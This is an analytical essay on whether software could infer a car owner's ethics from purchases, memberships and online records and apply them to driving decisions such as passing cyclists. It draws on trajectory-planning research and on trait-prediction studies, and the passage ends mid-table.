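# Whether software can infer a person's ethical views from indirect evidence and apply them to driving

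## The proposal to read a person's ethics from their records, and the objection to it

An ethics bot is a proposed program that would infer a person's moral preferences from records of their behavior and pass those preferences on to the machines they own. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni put the idea forward in 2016, with driverless cars as their main case, and restated it the following year. It is part of a wider discussion about how driverless cars should handle choices that are partly moral, such as how much room to leave a pedestrian or how much fuel to burn for passengers' comfort.

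Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a person who buys recycled paper, drives a Prius, gives money to the Sierra Club (an American environmental group), prefers local food and never buys Styrofoam cups. From this the bot would infer that the person places a high value on protecting the environment. It would then instruct the person's driverless car to refuel only with environmentally friendly petrol, to run the air conditioning only in hot weather and to turn the engine off at stops. Nobody had built such a bot for cars when they wrote, and they called the idea a research agenda.

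Each item in the example is a proxy, meaning a fact about a person, such as a purchase or a membership, that serves as indirect evidence of a moral view. The bot is trying to infer the person's ethical view, or what the person holds to be right in a kind of case, which can differ from what the person likes or usually does. Someone may think flying is wrong and still fly every summer. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a related point about preferences in general, which are facts about people and may rest on "mere personal desires and prejudices" as easily as on equality or justice. The paper was criticizing the Moral Machine, a website that collects the public's answers to crash dilemmas. Shopping records seem more exposed to the same criticism, since visitors to the website are at least answering a moral question.

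### How the bot would work

The Etzionis propose using many thousands of items about one person's acts, some from the public internet and some from the person's own computer and other devices. In 2016 they pointed out that data brokers already kept dossiers of up to 1,500 items per person on most Americans, covering purchases, property, finances and life events. They granted that the bots would raise serious privacy concerns, but thought people might as well benefit from information that advertisers were using anyway. They compare the computation to targeted advertising, where a program finds patterns in what someone buys and classifies the person by those patterns.

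The bot produces a set of specific preferences and the machine settings to match. The car receives no moral theory and does no moral reasoning. One profile is supposed to serve every device the person owns, so nobody needs separate bots for shopping and driving. If the records suggested that a person cared only about self-interest, for instance, the bot would set the shopping software to look for the best price and quality regardless of how the seller treats its workers, and the financial software to give to charity only when the tax deduction or the goodwill made up for the gift.

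The owner could edit the profile or override the bot's instructions at any time, and the bot would update itself at regular intervals as the owner's preferences changed. If the profile showed an owner that he had given less to charity over ten years than he had thought, he could tell his financial software to give more. The Etzionis also allow an owner to instruct the bot in advance to refuse any later attempt he makes to take over the car in a fit of road rage.

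The Etzionis offer the Nest thermostat as a precedent. The device logs the temperatures a household chooses for a week. It then uses a motion sensor to tell whether anyone is at home, saves energy when the house is empty and restores the household's preferred temperature when people return. More than a million people had used it by 2017. The Etzionis count it as a very simple ethics bot because it assesses people's preferences and applies them to the heating, which lets a household be as environmentally conscious as it likes.

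The thermostat is a weak precedent. It logs temperature settings to predict temperature settings, and it can do this without anyone establishing whether a household keeps its rooms at 18 degrees for the environment, to save money or for comfort. An ethics bot has to use evidence about paper and cups to decide how a car should drive. The thermostat's users could also feel when the device departed from their preferences, which car owners often could not. Many of them rejected its choice of temperature even when it was within two degrees of what they wanted, on the side better for the environment. An owner whose car passes pedestrians twenty centimetres closer than he thinks right may never notice, in which case an override would not help him.

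### The decisions it would cover

Much of the proposal's appeal is that the bot has few decisions to make. The Etzionis argue that society has already made most of a car's moral decisions by writing them into law. Every car must stop at a stop sign, keep to the speed limit and refrain from tailgating, and a driverless car should not deliberate about these rules any more than its owner should. The bot decides only what the law leaves open, such as whether to stop for a hitchhiker or a stranded motorist, which fuel to buy, and whether friends may borrow the car.

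Some decisions involve both law and ethics. The law requires cars to yield to pedestrians in many circumstances, but people with strong respect for others take extra care not to come near them at all. Etzioni and Etzioni would have the bot determine whether the car keeps close to the legal line or gives pedestrians a wide margin. This case matters more than the Prius example to whether the proposal could work in driving, because a narrow margin puts a particular stranger at risk and an owner's choice of fuel does not. Yet the Etzionis list five proxies for environmental concern and none for this kind of respect.

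The owner's preferences may be bad. For example, the bot might order the car to speed past a school because the owner would. The Etzionis answer that the law forbids this, and that society has judged, "rightly or wrongly", that the decisions the law leaves to individuals are not significantly harmful. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, would leave the owner less room, since they regard the trade-offs between values in car software as a political matter. The Etzionis' answer limits the damage that a faithful bot could do, but it does not address whether the bot has understood its owner correctly.

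The Etzionis think some situations are too rare and varied for either the law or the bot to cover. These include unavoidable-harm dilemmas, in which every option open to the car injures someone, and freak events, such as when a metallic balloon flew in front of a driverless car and confused it. They also think the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whom a runaway tram should hit, is a poor model for driving. In these rare cases, they would let chance decide who is harmed and have no-fault insurance compensate the victims. If a type of case kept recurring, people would revise the law or the bot's guidance to cover it. Because the Etzionis do not propose using a shopping history to decide whom a car should hit, a fair test of their proposal has to look at ordinary driving.

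### Why infer instead of asking

A more direct method is an ethics setting, a control by which a person tells a car how to weigh moral considerations. Tesla already let owners choose the distance their car keeps from the one in front, which is close to an ethics setting. The Etzionis do not object to such controls but doubt that they can handle many of the decisions. They cite research on retirement saving, organ donation and consumer technology in which most people kept the default, even when the choice was a simple yes or no. Their 2016 account adds that Facebook's five main privacy settings were enough to draw complaints of complexity. If every smart device in a household has such a menu, people will tire and choose without thinking the options through, or they will focus on two or three features of the choice and ignore the rest.

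The Etzionis also argue that records are better evidence than interviews and questionnaires, which collect what people profess, because professed attitudes correlate poorly with behaviour. A man may claim to attend church regularly while his records show that he often played golf during services and parked at the church only a few times a year. They add that people bring the same basic values to different pursuits, so what the bot learns from one part of a person's life should hold in the others.

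If people's attitudes and acts differ as often as the Etzionis believe, then acts are also poor evidence of attitudes. The golfer's records show that he misreported his Sundays, but not what he thinks he ought to do on them. He may well think he ought to be in church. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) describes a diner, Flora, who cares about animals and the environment but usually orders whatever sounds most appetising. O'Neill and colleagues add that even if she concluded that she ought to be a vegetarian, the roast beef sandwich might still tempt her. They use the example to explain why a person might want software to help her live up to her own values, not to answer the Etzionis. Still, a bot that learned Flora's ethics from her restaurant bills would infer that she is content to eat beef.

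If most people keep whatever setting they are given, as the finding about defaults suggests, then a good part of any digital record consists of settings the person never chose. A bot would need some way to distinguish those settings from ones that reflect the person's convictions.

The remaining claim is that people carry the same values into everything they do. The proposal depends heavily on it, because otherwise there would be no reason to use someone's grocery bill to decide how their car should drive. The Etzionis offer no evidence for this claim, which is empirical and could be true of only some values.

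They acknowledge other limits. Programs that recommend films and books, a much easier task, were in their words "still works in progress". They expect some moral preferences to be harder to determine than others. A person's idea of fairness might be very difficult to establish, whereas privacy looks easier, since most people fall into one of three known types: those who guard their data fiercely, those who will share it if the price is right and those who do not mind sharing it. They argue that even a weak ethics bot is preferable to leaving machines with no moral guidance, and that the approximation will improve with the technology. But a car without an ethics bot would still have some guidance, because its makers have to set how much room it gives pedestrians and how far it stays behind the car ahead, so the bot has to do better than a sensible default that is the same for everyone.

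### Its place in machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act on moral considerations. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan sort its methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. A top-down designer writes a moral theory or a set of principles into the program, for instance by having a car count the pedestrians in each lane and steer towards the fewest. A bottom-up designer gives the program many concrete cases, with expert or public judgements about what was right in each, and lets it generalise. A hybrid design combines fixed principles with learning from cases.

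The Etzionis argue against relying solely on either a moral theory or learning from human drivers. They argue that any moral theory, applied strictly, will eventually require something that most people find unacceptable. A car programmed to minimise damage, for example, might aim for the cheaper of two vehicles. They object that observing human drivers "will not teach these machines what is ethical, but what is common", which may include speeding and tailgating. Crashes are also too rare to provide enough examples. In 2013 there were 77 injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so they argue that a car would have to follow one person for several lifetimes to learn how that person chooses between victims. The injury rate supports this, since at 10,000 miles a year it works out to one injury of any kind about every 130 years.

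Yet an ethics bot also learns from what people do, and it is hard to see why observing one person instead of many should reveal more than what is common. The Etzionis notice the resemblance, but reply that the bot does not acquire any ethics and merely "reads" the owner's preferences, applying them only where the law allows. The legal limit rules out speeding and tailgating, but the reply does not establish that a log of what the owner commonly does reveals what the owner thinks is right.

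The bot takes its moral content from a different kind of source than most work in machine ethics does. The customer-service monitor in *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) checks conversations against a company's own code of conduct. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), look for principles in the considered judgements of ethicists, partly because they think that human beings have evolved to favour themselves and their own group and are generally far from ideal moral reasoners. Designers who want the individual user's values can ask the user to state them. In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026), users supply a profile that ranks ethical considerations, such as the precedence of emergencies, and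 the robot works from that ranking. All of these approaches start from somebody's explicit statement about right and wrong. Because a purchase history contains no such statement, the bot has to supply the moral meaning itself.

### The objection

The sceptical reply to the Etzionis is that evidence of this kind is unlikely to give relevant or accurate guidance for the choices a car faces. O'Neill and colleagues come close to this objection when discussing software that would help people act on their own values. They suggest that such a system might learn those values from surveys, follow-up questions to fill gaps, the user's feedback on its recommendations, and inference from behaviour, for which they cite the Etzionis. They call some of these methods "quite futuristic" and existing efforts "very rudimentary". They wrote in 2022, before language models that can process a person's whole correspondence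 were widely used, so their assessment is little guide to what software could infer today. Their doubts about whose values the system would follow are less dated. The designers' own choices and interests will shape any such system, and O'Neill and colleagues see serious reasons to doubt that users could ever adequately confirm that it was following their values and not somebody else's.

Neither point shows exactly where the inference from records to driving might break. For that it helps to set out what the proposal needs. It depends on four claims:

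1. The records reveal what the person values.
2. Those values bear on the decisions the car has to make.
3. Knowing the values allows the bot to predict what the person would think right in those decisions.
4. The person has a stable view on the matter, so that there is something to predict.

The Prius can illustrate all of them. Its owner may have bought it to save on fuel or taken it over from a relative, in which case the record is misleading evidence of concern for the environment. Even if the owner does care about the environment, that bears on whether the engine should idle but has no obvious connection with how closely the car should pass a pedestrian. Respect for other people does bear on passing distance, but two respectful owners could still disagree. One might want the widest possible berth, while the other might think that swinging out endangers oncoming traffic. Many owners have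 perhaps never considered the question and would answer it differently from one day to the next.

Relevance is whether a piece of evidence bears on the decision at hand, and accuracy is how often a prediction of a person's view matches the view they hold. Evidence can have either without the other. A bot might predict every owner's environmental values correctly and still have no useful evidence about what the car should do at a crossing. Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. If eight owners in ten want a wide margin, a car that gives everybody a wide margin matches its owner's view 80 per cent of the time without using any records. Replacing that rule with a bot that is right 75 per cent of the time would do harm, because the car would match its owner's view less often.

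Much of the evidence on these claims consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), with a minus sign when one falls as the other rises. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so an *r* of 0.3 accounts for 9 per cent of the variation.

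Correlations also shrink along a chain, so the objection can hold even if none of the four claims is flatly false. In an invented example, a score computed from a person's records correlates at 0.5 with how much the person really respects others, and that respect correlates at 0.3 with wanting a wide margin around pedestrians. If the records carry no further information about the margin, the score's correlation with wanting a wide one is the product of the two, 0.15. The score then accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences between owners in that preference. This makes it nearly useless for setting one person's car, even though a psychologist might consider each of the original correlations a good result.

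A defender of the bot could propose that the program skip values and look for direct statistical links between people's records and their views about driving, whatever the reason for those links. The multiplication above would then no longer set the limit. O'Neill and colleagues mention a similar method, which they credit to Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, that infers one person's values from correlations across a population. But the program would need a large group of people whose views about driving it already knew, and the way to learn those views is to ask. It would also need fresh answers for each new kind of decision, so it would lose the single profile that was supposed to serve the thermostat, the shopping and the car.

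## Which driving decisions a person's ethics could settle

Whether a shopping record is relevant depends on the decision the car faces. Driving decisions with a moral side fall roughly into four kinds. The first and rarest are dilemmas in which every option harms someone. The second are everyday risk decisions, such as the choice of speed, gap or lane position, which shift small risks from one road user to another. The third are decisions about whether to bend a traffic rule for a reason, such as crossing a solid line to give a cyclist more room. The fourth mainly concern resources or courtesy, such as how much fuel to burn or whether to let another driver merge.

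| Kind of decision | Moral information the car needs | What a purchase or membership could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable-harm dilemma | Whose injury counts for more, and whether steering into someone is worse than failing to avoid them | Almost nothing |
| Everyday risk decision | How much risk the owner would accept to spare other people a given risk | At most, that she cares about a certain group |
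| Bending a traffic rule | Which reasons justify which breaches | A hint about her attitude to rules in general |
| Resource or courtesy choice | How much money, time or comfort she would give up | Often which way she leans, seldom how far |

The kinds partly overlap. For example, driving more slowly both saves fuel and makes a collision with a pedestrian less dangerous. But the information in the middle column differs enough between kinds that evidence about one may be useless for another.

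### Passing a cyclist

Everyday risk decisions are the most important test because cars make them constantly and they affect other people. In an invented example, a car comes up behind a cyclist and can pass in either of two positions. Position A, close to the cyclist, carries a risk of serious injury of 4 in a million for the cyclist and 1 in a million for the car's owner, who is its only occupant. Position B, further out towards the oncoming lane, lowers the cyclist's risk to 1 in a million and raises the owner's to 3 in a million. For simplicity, the example ignores the risk to oncoming drivers.

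If both people count equally, B is better, with a total risk of 4 against 5 for A. If the owner counts her own risk *k* times as heavily as the cyclist's, the weighted total is 4 + *k* for position A and 1 + 3*k* for position B, so A is better only if *k* is greater than 1.5. Choosing the position she would prefer therefore requires knowing whether her *k* is above 1.5, and a donation record doesn't include that ratio. A woman who gives to a hospital presumably cares about injured strangers, but she could still count her own risk double.

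The threshold of 1.5 is the risk that B spares the cyclist divided by the risk that B adds for the owner, so it depends on the road conditions. If swinging out added only half of one in a million to the owner's risk, the threshold would rise to 6, and nearly all the owners who disagreed with each other in the first case might want B. An owner's ethics settles the matter only when the threshold falls within the range over which owners differ. This helps the ethics bot a little, because it would need only a rough estimate of *k* for many passes.

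The ratio may also depend on who is in the car. An owner who would accept more risk to herself to protect a cyclist might refuse to impose that risk on her daughter in the back seat or on a friend who has borrowed the car.

Even risks this small can matter morally, because they add up. Over ten million such passes, position A would result in serious injuries to about 40 cyclists and 10 occupants, and position B to about 10 cyclists and 30 occupants.

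### How trajectory planners divide risk

Researchers have built software that makes this trade explicitly. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a trajectory planner, the software that chooses a driverless car's path and speed over the next few seconds. The planner generates many candidate trajectories and estimates the risk each would impose on every nearby road user. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate uses the masses and speeds of the parties and the angle and area of impact, with coefficients the researchers fitted to American crash records. They deliberately left out age and sex.

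The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind, and it may choose a trajectory above the limit only when it has no acceptable alternative. Among the acceptable trajectories it picks the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, comfort and progress. The risk part has this form:

risk cost = *w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × average gap between people's risks + *w*₃ × worst possible harm − *w*₁ × discount for responsibility

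The average reflects a utilitarian concern with total risk, and the gap reflects a concern with equal treatment. The third term, which comes from John Rawls's theory of justice, protects whoever could suffer the greatest harm, even if that harm is unlikely. The discount gives less weight to the risk faced by people who are responsible for it.

These principles can conflict. In the original cyclist example, B has both the lower average risk and the smaller gap. Suppose a parked van narrows the road, so that B now gives the cyclist a risk of 2 in a million and the owner 3.5. A then has the lower average (2.5 against 2.75), but B still has the smaller gap (1.5 against 3). Choosing as the owner would requires knowing how much extra total risk she would accept to make the two risks more equal, and it is hard to think of a purchase that would be evidence of that.

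Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They looked at the 100 highest risks that each group of road users faced. The car's own risks were similar under both planners, but other people's were lower under the ethical one, especially those of pedestrians and cyclists. But in the accidents that occurred in the simulation, the two planners did similar harm to other road users. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of accidents and partly to errors in the risk model.

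They gave every principle equal weight in these tests and left open what the weights should be. They say that countries, cultures or even individuals may want different weights, and they call user choice an important requirement. But they also say the weights should come from a consensus among all road users. An ethics bot could support user choice, but it would work against consensus if it gave each owner a private set of weights. Their next step was to study users' preferences about the parameters directly.

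More recent planners also leave the choice of weights open. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards and penalties. Their program learns to reduce a measure of risk that combines the average, equality and worst-harm principles, which they contrast with a selfish measure that counts only the risk to the car. They trained and tested it in simulation on recordings of real American traffic, and report that it reduced ethical risk compared with baseline methods while maintaining driving performance.

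Li and Okhrin treat all road users equally in their ethical cost, but note that designers could give pedestrians and cyclists extra weight. Their separate reward for ordinary driving already does something similar, deducting 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle. It also awards 25 points for reaching the destination. An engineer has to choose numbers like these even when nobody describes them as moral.

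Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that earlier planners measured risk only from the car's point of view. A driver cannot predict that a car in her blind spot is about to cut in, so the manoeuvre is riskier from her point of view than from that car's. They ran 683 simulated scenarios with three settings. The egoistic setting minimised risk as seen from the car's position, the altruistic setting minimised risk as seen by everyone else, and the collective setting minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered every other road user's risk by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Those percentages start from different baselines, so they do not show how much one person's risk rose for a given reduction in another's.

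The altruistic setting had the worst overall result. It put the car at considerable extra risk without consistently making other people much safer than the collective setting did. If the ethics bot correctly inferred that its owner was an altruist and chose the altruistic setting, she would run a large risk for little benefit to anyone, which is presumably not what she wants. To avoid this mistake, the bot would need information on how each setting performs in traffic as well as on her values.

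It is unclear how much individuals differ on these decisions. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) studied how almost 11,000 people in eight countries wanted to distribute traffic risks. Preferences were strikingly similar across cultures, and the vast majority in every country departed from simply minimising the probability of an accident. These results favour a common setting over a personal one, but people within each country may still differ, and those who reject the same rule may disagree about the ratio in the cyclist example.

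### The dispute over trolley cases

Lane positions have attracted much less public attention than crashes in which a car must choose whom to hit. Etzioni and Etzioni call reasoning from such crashes the "outlier fallacy". A trolley case typically offers two options and no way to change the conditions. It also assumes that two deaths are obviously worse than one, although most people would not value a child and a 95-year-old with terminal cancer equally. The Etzionis cite the legal adage that hard cases make bad law, meaning that decisions made in extreme circumstances make poor general rules, and they think the same is true of ethics. They acknowledge that any statistical learning program will have trouble predicting events four or five standard deviations from the average. But they add that such events are rare by definition, and that human drivers often react to them unpredictably too.

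Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects that trolley cases misrepresent how a driverless car decides. Its sensors have limited range, other objects block their view, and the scene changes while the computer is processing it. The car therefore works with probabilities, choosing an action based on its expected reward over a series of steps, observing what happens, revising its estimates and choosing again. The person in a trolley case makes one decision and knows exactly what will follow. Roff also doubts that engineers could train a car to handle such cases, because the car would have to train on hundreds or thousands of variants and somebody would have to specify the right answer for each.

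*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) argues against using dilemmas as benchmarks, which are sets of test cases with a way of scoring programs on them. Some researchers take the public's answers to crash dilemmas, such as those collected by the Moral Machine website, and score a program by how closely it agrees with them. LaCroix calls this a category mistake. Matching the most popular answers in a survey does not make a program ethical. Philosophers design a dilemma to have no clear solution, then vary its details to find out which of them change people's reactions. Philippa Foot, for example, used her original trolley case in an argument about abortion, to explore the difference between a duty to help and a duty not to harm.

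LaCroix's criticism is less damaging to an ethics bot than to these benchmarks. The bot is meant to match its owner's views, so her views are the right thing to measure. LaCroix accepts that proxies can be appropriate if they really represent what they stand for and researchers know what they are measuring. An owner's answers to dilemmas might meet those conditions, but her receipts are much less direct evidence of her views.

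Roff quotes the philosopher Patrick Lin, who defends trolley cases. Lin concedes that unavoidable crashes may be rare, but argues that the cases isolate assumptions about, for example, whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. He also points out that a car's designers, unlike a driver in an emergency, have time to get the answer right and so bear more responsibility for a bad outcome.

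Much of Lin's argument is consistent with Roff's account of the software, under which people still have to choose the rewards. A car that decides step by step under uncertainty still needs one number for a cyclist's injury and another for its occupant's. In the original passing example, uncertainty makes the risks small, but the choice still depends on *k*. Combining a million of those passes into a single event gives a trolley case. Position A injures four cyclists and one occupant, position B injures one cyclist and three occupants, and the threshold for *k* is still 1.5.

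However, an owner's answer to the trolley case may not carry over to the road. Roff cites the Allais paradox, in which people's choices between gambles violate the standard theory of rational choice. In its best-known form, people give a guaranteed outcome more weight than the theory allows. An owner might refuse to pick a victim when injury is certain, yet have a clear opinion about how much room to give a cyclist. Dilemmas help show that a car needs to weigh outcomes against each other, but ordinary cases seem a better place to measure the weights an owner would choose. A purchase history does not supply those weights in either kind of case, because it does not record whether the owner thinks swerving into one person is worse than failing to avoid two.

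### Bending a rule for a reason

In the Etzionis' account, the bot is not used for choices the law already settles, which would seem to exclude every breach of a traffic rule. But following a rule to the letter can defeat its purpose. A car that never crosses a solid line may wait indefinitely behind a broken-down van, or squeeze past a cyclist to stay in its lane. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) points out that drivers, cyclists, pedestrians, policymakers and others with a stake in such decisions may rank safety, legality, efficiency and social norms differently.

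To follow its owner's views on when to break traffic rules, a car would need information about which violations she accepts, for what reasons and at whose risk. Buying a radar detector would be some evidence that she is willing to speed. Most purchases have less to do with driving, and even this one does not show whether she would cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room. Filing her taxes on time might suggest that she respects rules, or only that she fears fines.

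Geisslinger and colleagues' discount for responsibility also requires a decision about how much protection people forfeit by being careless. Suppose the cyclist in the original example is riding without lights, and the car therefore counts only half of her risk. Position A now scores 3 and position B scores 3.5, so the car switches to A, which has the lower score, even though the car's owner gives no special weight to her own safety. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of the discount for breaking a rule to future research. They also left the principle out of their simulations, because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. People probably disagree about how much a careless cyclist's risk should count, but their shopping is unlikely to reveal their views on it.

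### Fuel, comfort and courtesy

Purchases are most informative about driving decisions that affect resource use. Someone who pays extra for recycled paper has made a small sacrifice for the environment, and letting her car switch off its engine at stops would be a similar sacrifice for the same purpose.

Even for these decisions, the bot mostly learns the direction of a person's preference. The Etzionis would have an environmentalist's car turn on the air conditioning only when the temperature is high, but the fact that someone buys recycled paper does not show whether high means 24 degrees or 30. Roff gives the conflict between saving energy and keeping people comfortable as an example of a trade-off that engineers have to resolve when a system has several objectives. Some of these choices are also disappearing, because two of the Etzionis' three examples, using environmentally friendly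 petrol and not leaving the engine idling, do not apply to electric cars.

Courtesy is harder to infer because no obvious purchase indicates that a driver is considerate. It is also hard to separate from risk. In one of Tolksdorf and colleagues' simulations, a car with the collective setting had to merge into a line of traffic. It accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they could not. The car applied the same weights in both cases, though an observer might have called it pushy in the first and polite in the second.

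Proxies therefore give the clearest guidance on low-stakes choices, where a mistake loses the owner a little money or comfort. They give far less on speed and lane position, where a mistake can seriously injure someone else, and the Etzionis themselves leave dilemmas, where the stakes are highest, to chance. The small choices add up over millions of cars, so getting them right has some value, but an "eco" button would handle most of them.

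### Memberships that bear on risk

Some proxies may be exceptions to this pattern, such as membership of a cycling club. A member probably rides and knows what a close pass feels like, so she may want cars to leave more room. But she may also have joined for the races or the insurance.

If the charitable reading is right and she counts her own risk at 0.7 times a cyclist's, her car should choose position B in the original example. Equal weights also lead to B, so the bot's inference, though correct, doesn't change the decision. It would change the decision beside the parked van if only total risk matters there, because equal weights lead to A but an owner whose *k* is below 0.8 would want B. Her membership is relevant in that case, provided that the bot can distinguish 0.7 from 0.9.

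To change the decision in the original example, the bot would need evidence that an owner counts her own risk more than one and a half times as heavily as a cyclist's. Her choice of a heavy car for its crash protection wouldn't establish this. She may have chosen it to protect her children, and she can want to survive a collision without thinking that a cyclist ought to run a larger risk to spare her.

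Support for a road-safety group could be better evidence if the group campaigns for something specific. Someone who pays to support a minimum passing distance of 1.5 metres, or lower speeds on residential streets, has come close to stating a view about driving, which the car could apply with very little inference. She may never have considered the disadvantages of the extra distance for oncoming drivers or herself, so the car would still lack a ratio for weighing these interests in hard cases, but it would have a sensible starting point.

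Such memberships are probably uncommon, and people who have never joined a group may care just as much as its members. At most, a bot could reasonably start from the default and give cyclists somewhat more room when the owner belongs to such a group. To decide how much more, its designers would have to ask members and other owners what they want from a car.

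## What purchases, memberships and online records reveal about a person's values

A car can use its owner's donations or club memberships as a guide only if they reflect something the owner values. Researchers have tested how well programs can infer people's traits from Facebook activity, web browsing and bank transactions. The programs identify some traits, such as gender, quite reliably, but they are much worse at identifying moral values.

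### Why a purchase is ambiguous

A person who buys a hybrid car may care less about her emissions than about saving money on fuel or impressing her neighbours. Perhaps she has always bought that make, or the dealer had nothing else in stock. If she shares the car with her husband, it may appear in both their records although only one of them chose it. Not owning a hybrid is just as ambiguous, since a committed environmentalist may be unable to afford one.

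Spending records are often ambiguous in this way. Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire point out in *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?* that much of what people spend goes on fixed costs such as groceries and bills, or on partners and children. They also suggest that the same purchase can mean different things for different buyers. For example, jewellery might indicate materialism in a woman but agreeableness in a man, who is more likely to be buying it for someone he loves. Their predictions were slightly less accurate for people in deprived areas, possibly because people there have fewer ways to spend according to their preferences, but the statistical evidence for this difference was weak.

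People can also be wrong about the effects of their purchases. O'Neill and colleagues imagine that their diner, Flora, wrongly believes local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon. If she orders the beef to help the climate, a bot with accurate carbon figures would count the order as evidence that she doesn't care about the climate. She might also eat chicken her grandmother has cooked, despite her concern for animals, to avoid hurting her grandmother's feelings.

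Research on artificial ethics assistants, programs meant to help people make better moral decisions, starts from this gap between what people choose and what they value. One job O'Neill and colleagues propose for an assistant is to point out conflicts between a person's moral views and her actions. It can do this only if it learns her views from something other than those actions.

### What one purchase is worth as evidence

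An ambiguous purchase can still be useful evidence. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new information, can be used to calculate how useful. In an invented population of 100,000 drivers, 30 per cent put the environment first. Of these 30,000, 12 per cent (3,600) drive a hybrid. Of the other 70,000, 4 per cent (2,800) drive one for reasons such as cost or habit. So 3,600 of the 6,400 hybrid drivers, or 56 per cent, put the environment first. Knowing that someone drives a hybrid nearly doubles the probability from 30 per cent, but a bot that assumed every hybrid driver puts the environment first would be wrong about almost half of them.

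Suppose that 10 per cent of people who put the environment first give money to an environmental charity, compared with 1 per cent of others, and that hybrid drivers in each group are as likely to give as everyone else in the group. Then 360 of the 3,600 environmentalists with hybrids are donors, as are 28 of the other 2,800 hybrid drivers. A hybrid driver who donates therefore has a 93 per cent chance (360 out of 388) of putting the environment first.

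That certainty applies to very few people, since only 388 drivers in 100,000 have both a hybrid and a donation on record. Of the 30,000 environmentalists, 23,760 have neither. A bot with no records could assume that nobody puts the environment first and be right about 70 per cent of drivers. With the best possible use of both cues, it would be right about 73 per cent of them.

The 93 per cent also depends on the two cues being independent within each group, which they often aren't. People who buy a hybrid to fit in with their neighbours may donate for the same reason. Suppose that among hybrid drivers, 15 per cent of those who put the environment first donate, and 5 per cent of the others. A donation is then only three times as likely among the environmentalists, and the probability that a hybrid driver who donates is one of them is 540 out of 680, or 79 per cent. A bot that assumed independence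 would still calculate 93 per cent. If the charity sent every donor its magazine, the correct probability would stay at 79 per cent, but the bot might count the subscription as another independent cue, ten times as likely among environmentalists, and raise its estimate to 99 per cent.

Even a justified 93 per cent concerns only the environment, and not how much risk the owner would accept to spare a cyclist.

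### What programs can infer from Likes and browsing

A program can avoid interpreting purchases one at a time if it learns from many people whose traits researchers already know. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, did this with 58,466 American volunteers and their Facebook Likes, which endorse pages about things such as products, musicians and sports. The average volunteer had 170 Likes. The researchers condensed the table of who liked what into 100 summary dimensions, used these to predict each trait, and tested the predictions on volunteers whose data they had not used to fit the model.

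AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of people, one from each group. The model's AUC was 95 per cent for distinguishing Black from white Americans, 93 per cent for men from women, 85 per cent for Democrats from Republicans and 82 per cent for Christians from Muslims. Given one Democrat and one Republican, for example, it gave the Democrat the higher probability of being a Democrat 85 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Labelling a single person is harder. If the model's scores for the two parties form bell curves of equal width and the parties are the same size, an AUC of 85 per cent corresponds to putting about 77 per cent of people in the right party.

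Most of the useful Likes had no obvious connection with the trait they predicted. Liking curly fries, for example, was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5 per cent of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model relied on popular pages that were only mildly informative. Kosinski and colleagues thought that devices such as cars could one day adjust their behaviour to each user's inferred profile, an idea similar to the ethics bot.

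They also predicted personality, which psychologists usually describe with five broad traits. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion, and lower for the other three. The openness result is better than it looks, because when people took the same short questionnaire twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used a longer questionnaire and 86,220 volunteers, and reported an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for ratings by the volunteers' Facebook friends. This shows that a program can predict some things about a person more accurately than her friends can, but personality is not a moral view, and an extravert may think that a car should put its passengers first or that it should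 never do so.

*Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2017) directly tested whether digital behaviour predicts moral values. The researchers recruited 7,633 American adults. Of these, 5,008 let the researchers log their desktop browsing for a month, and the other 2,625 shared their phone browsing and app use. Everyone completed a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Another questionnaire measured ten general values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). For each concern or value, the researchers divided people at the median into high and low scorers and trained a program to tell them apart.

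| What the program had to infer | AUC from Likes (Kosinski and colleagues) | AUC from browsing or apps (Kalimeri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93% | 90% |
| Democrat or Republican | 85% | 70% |
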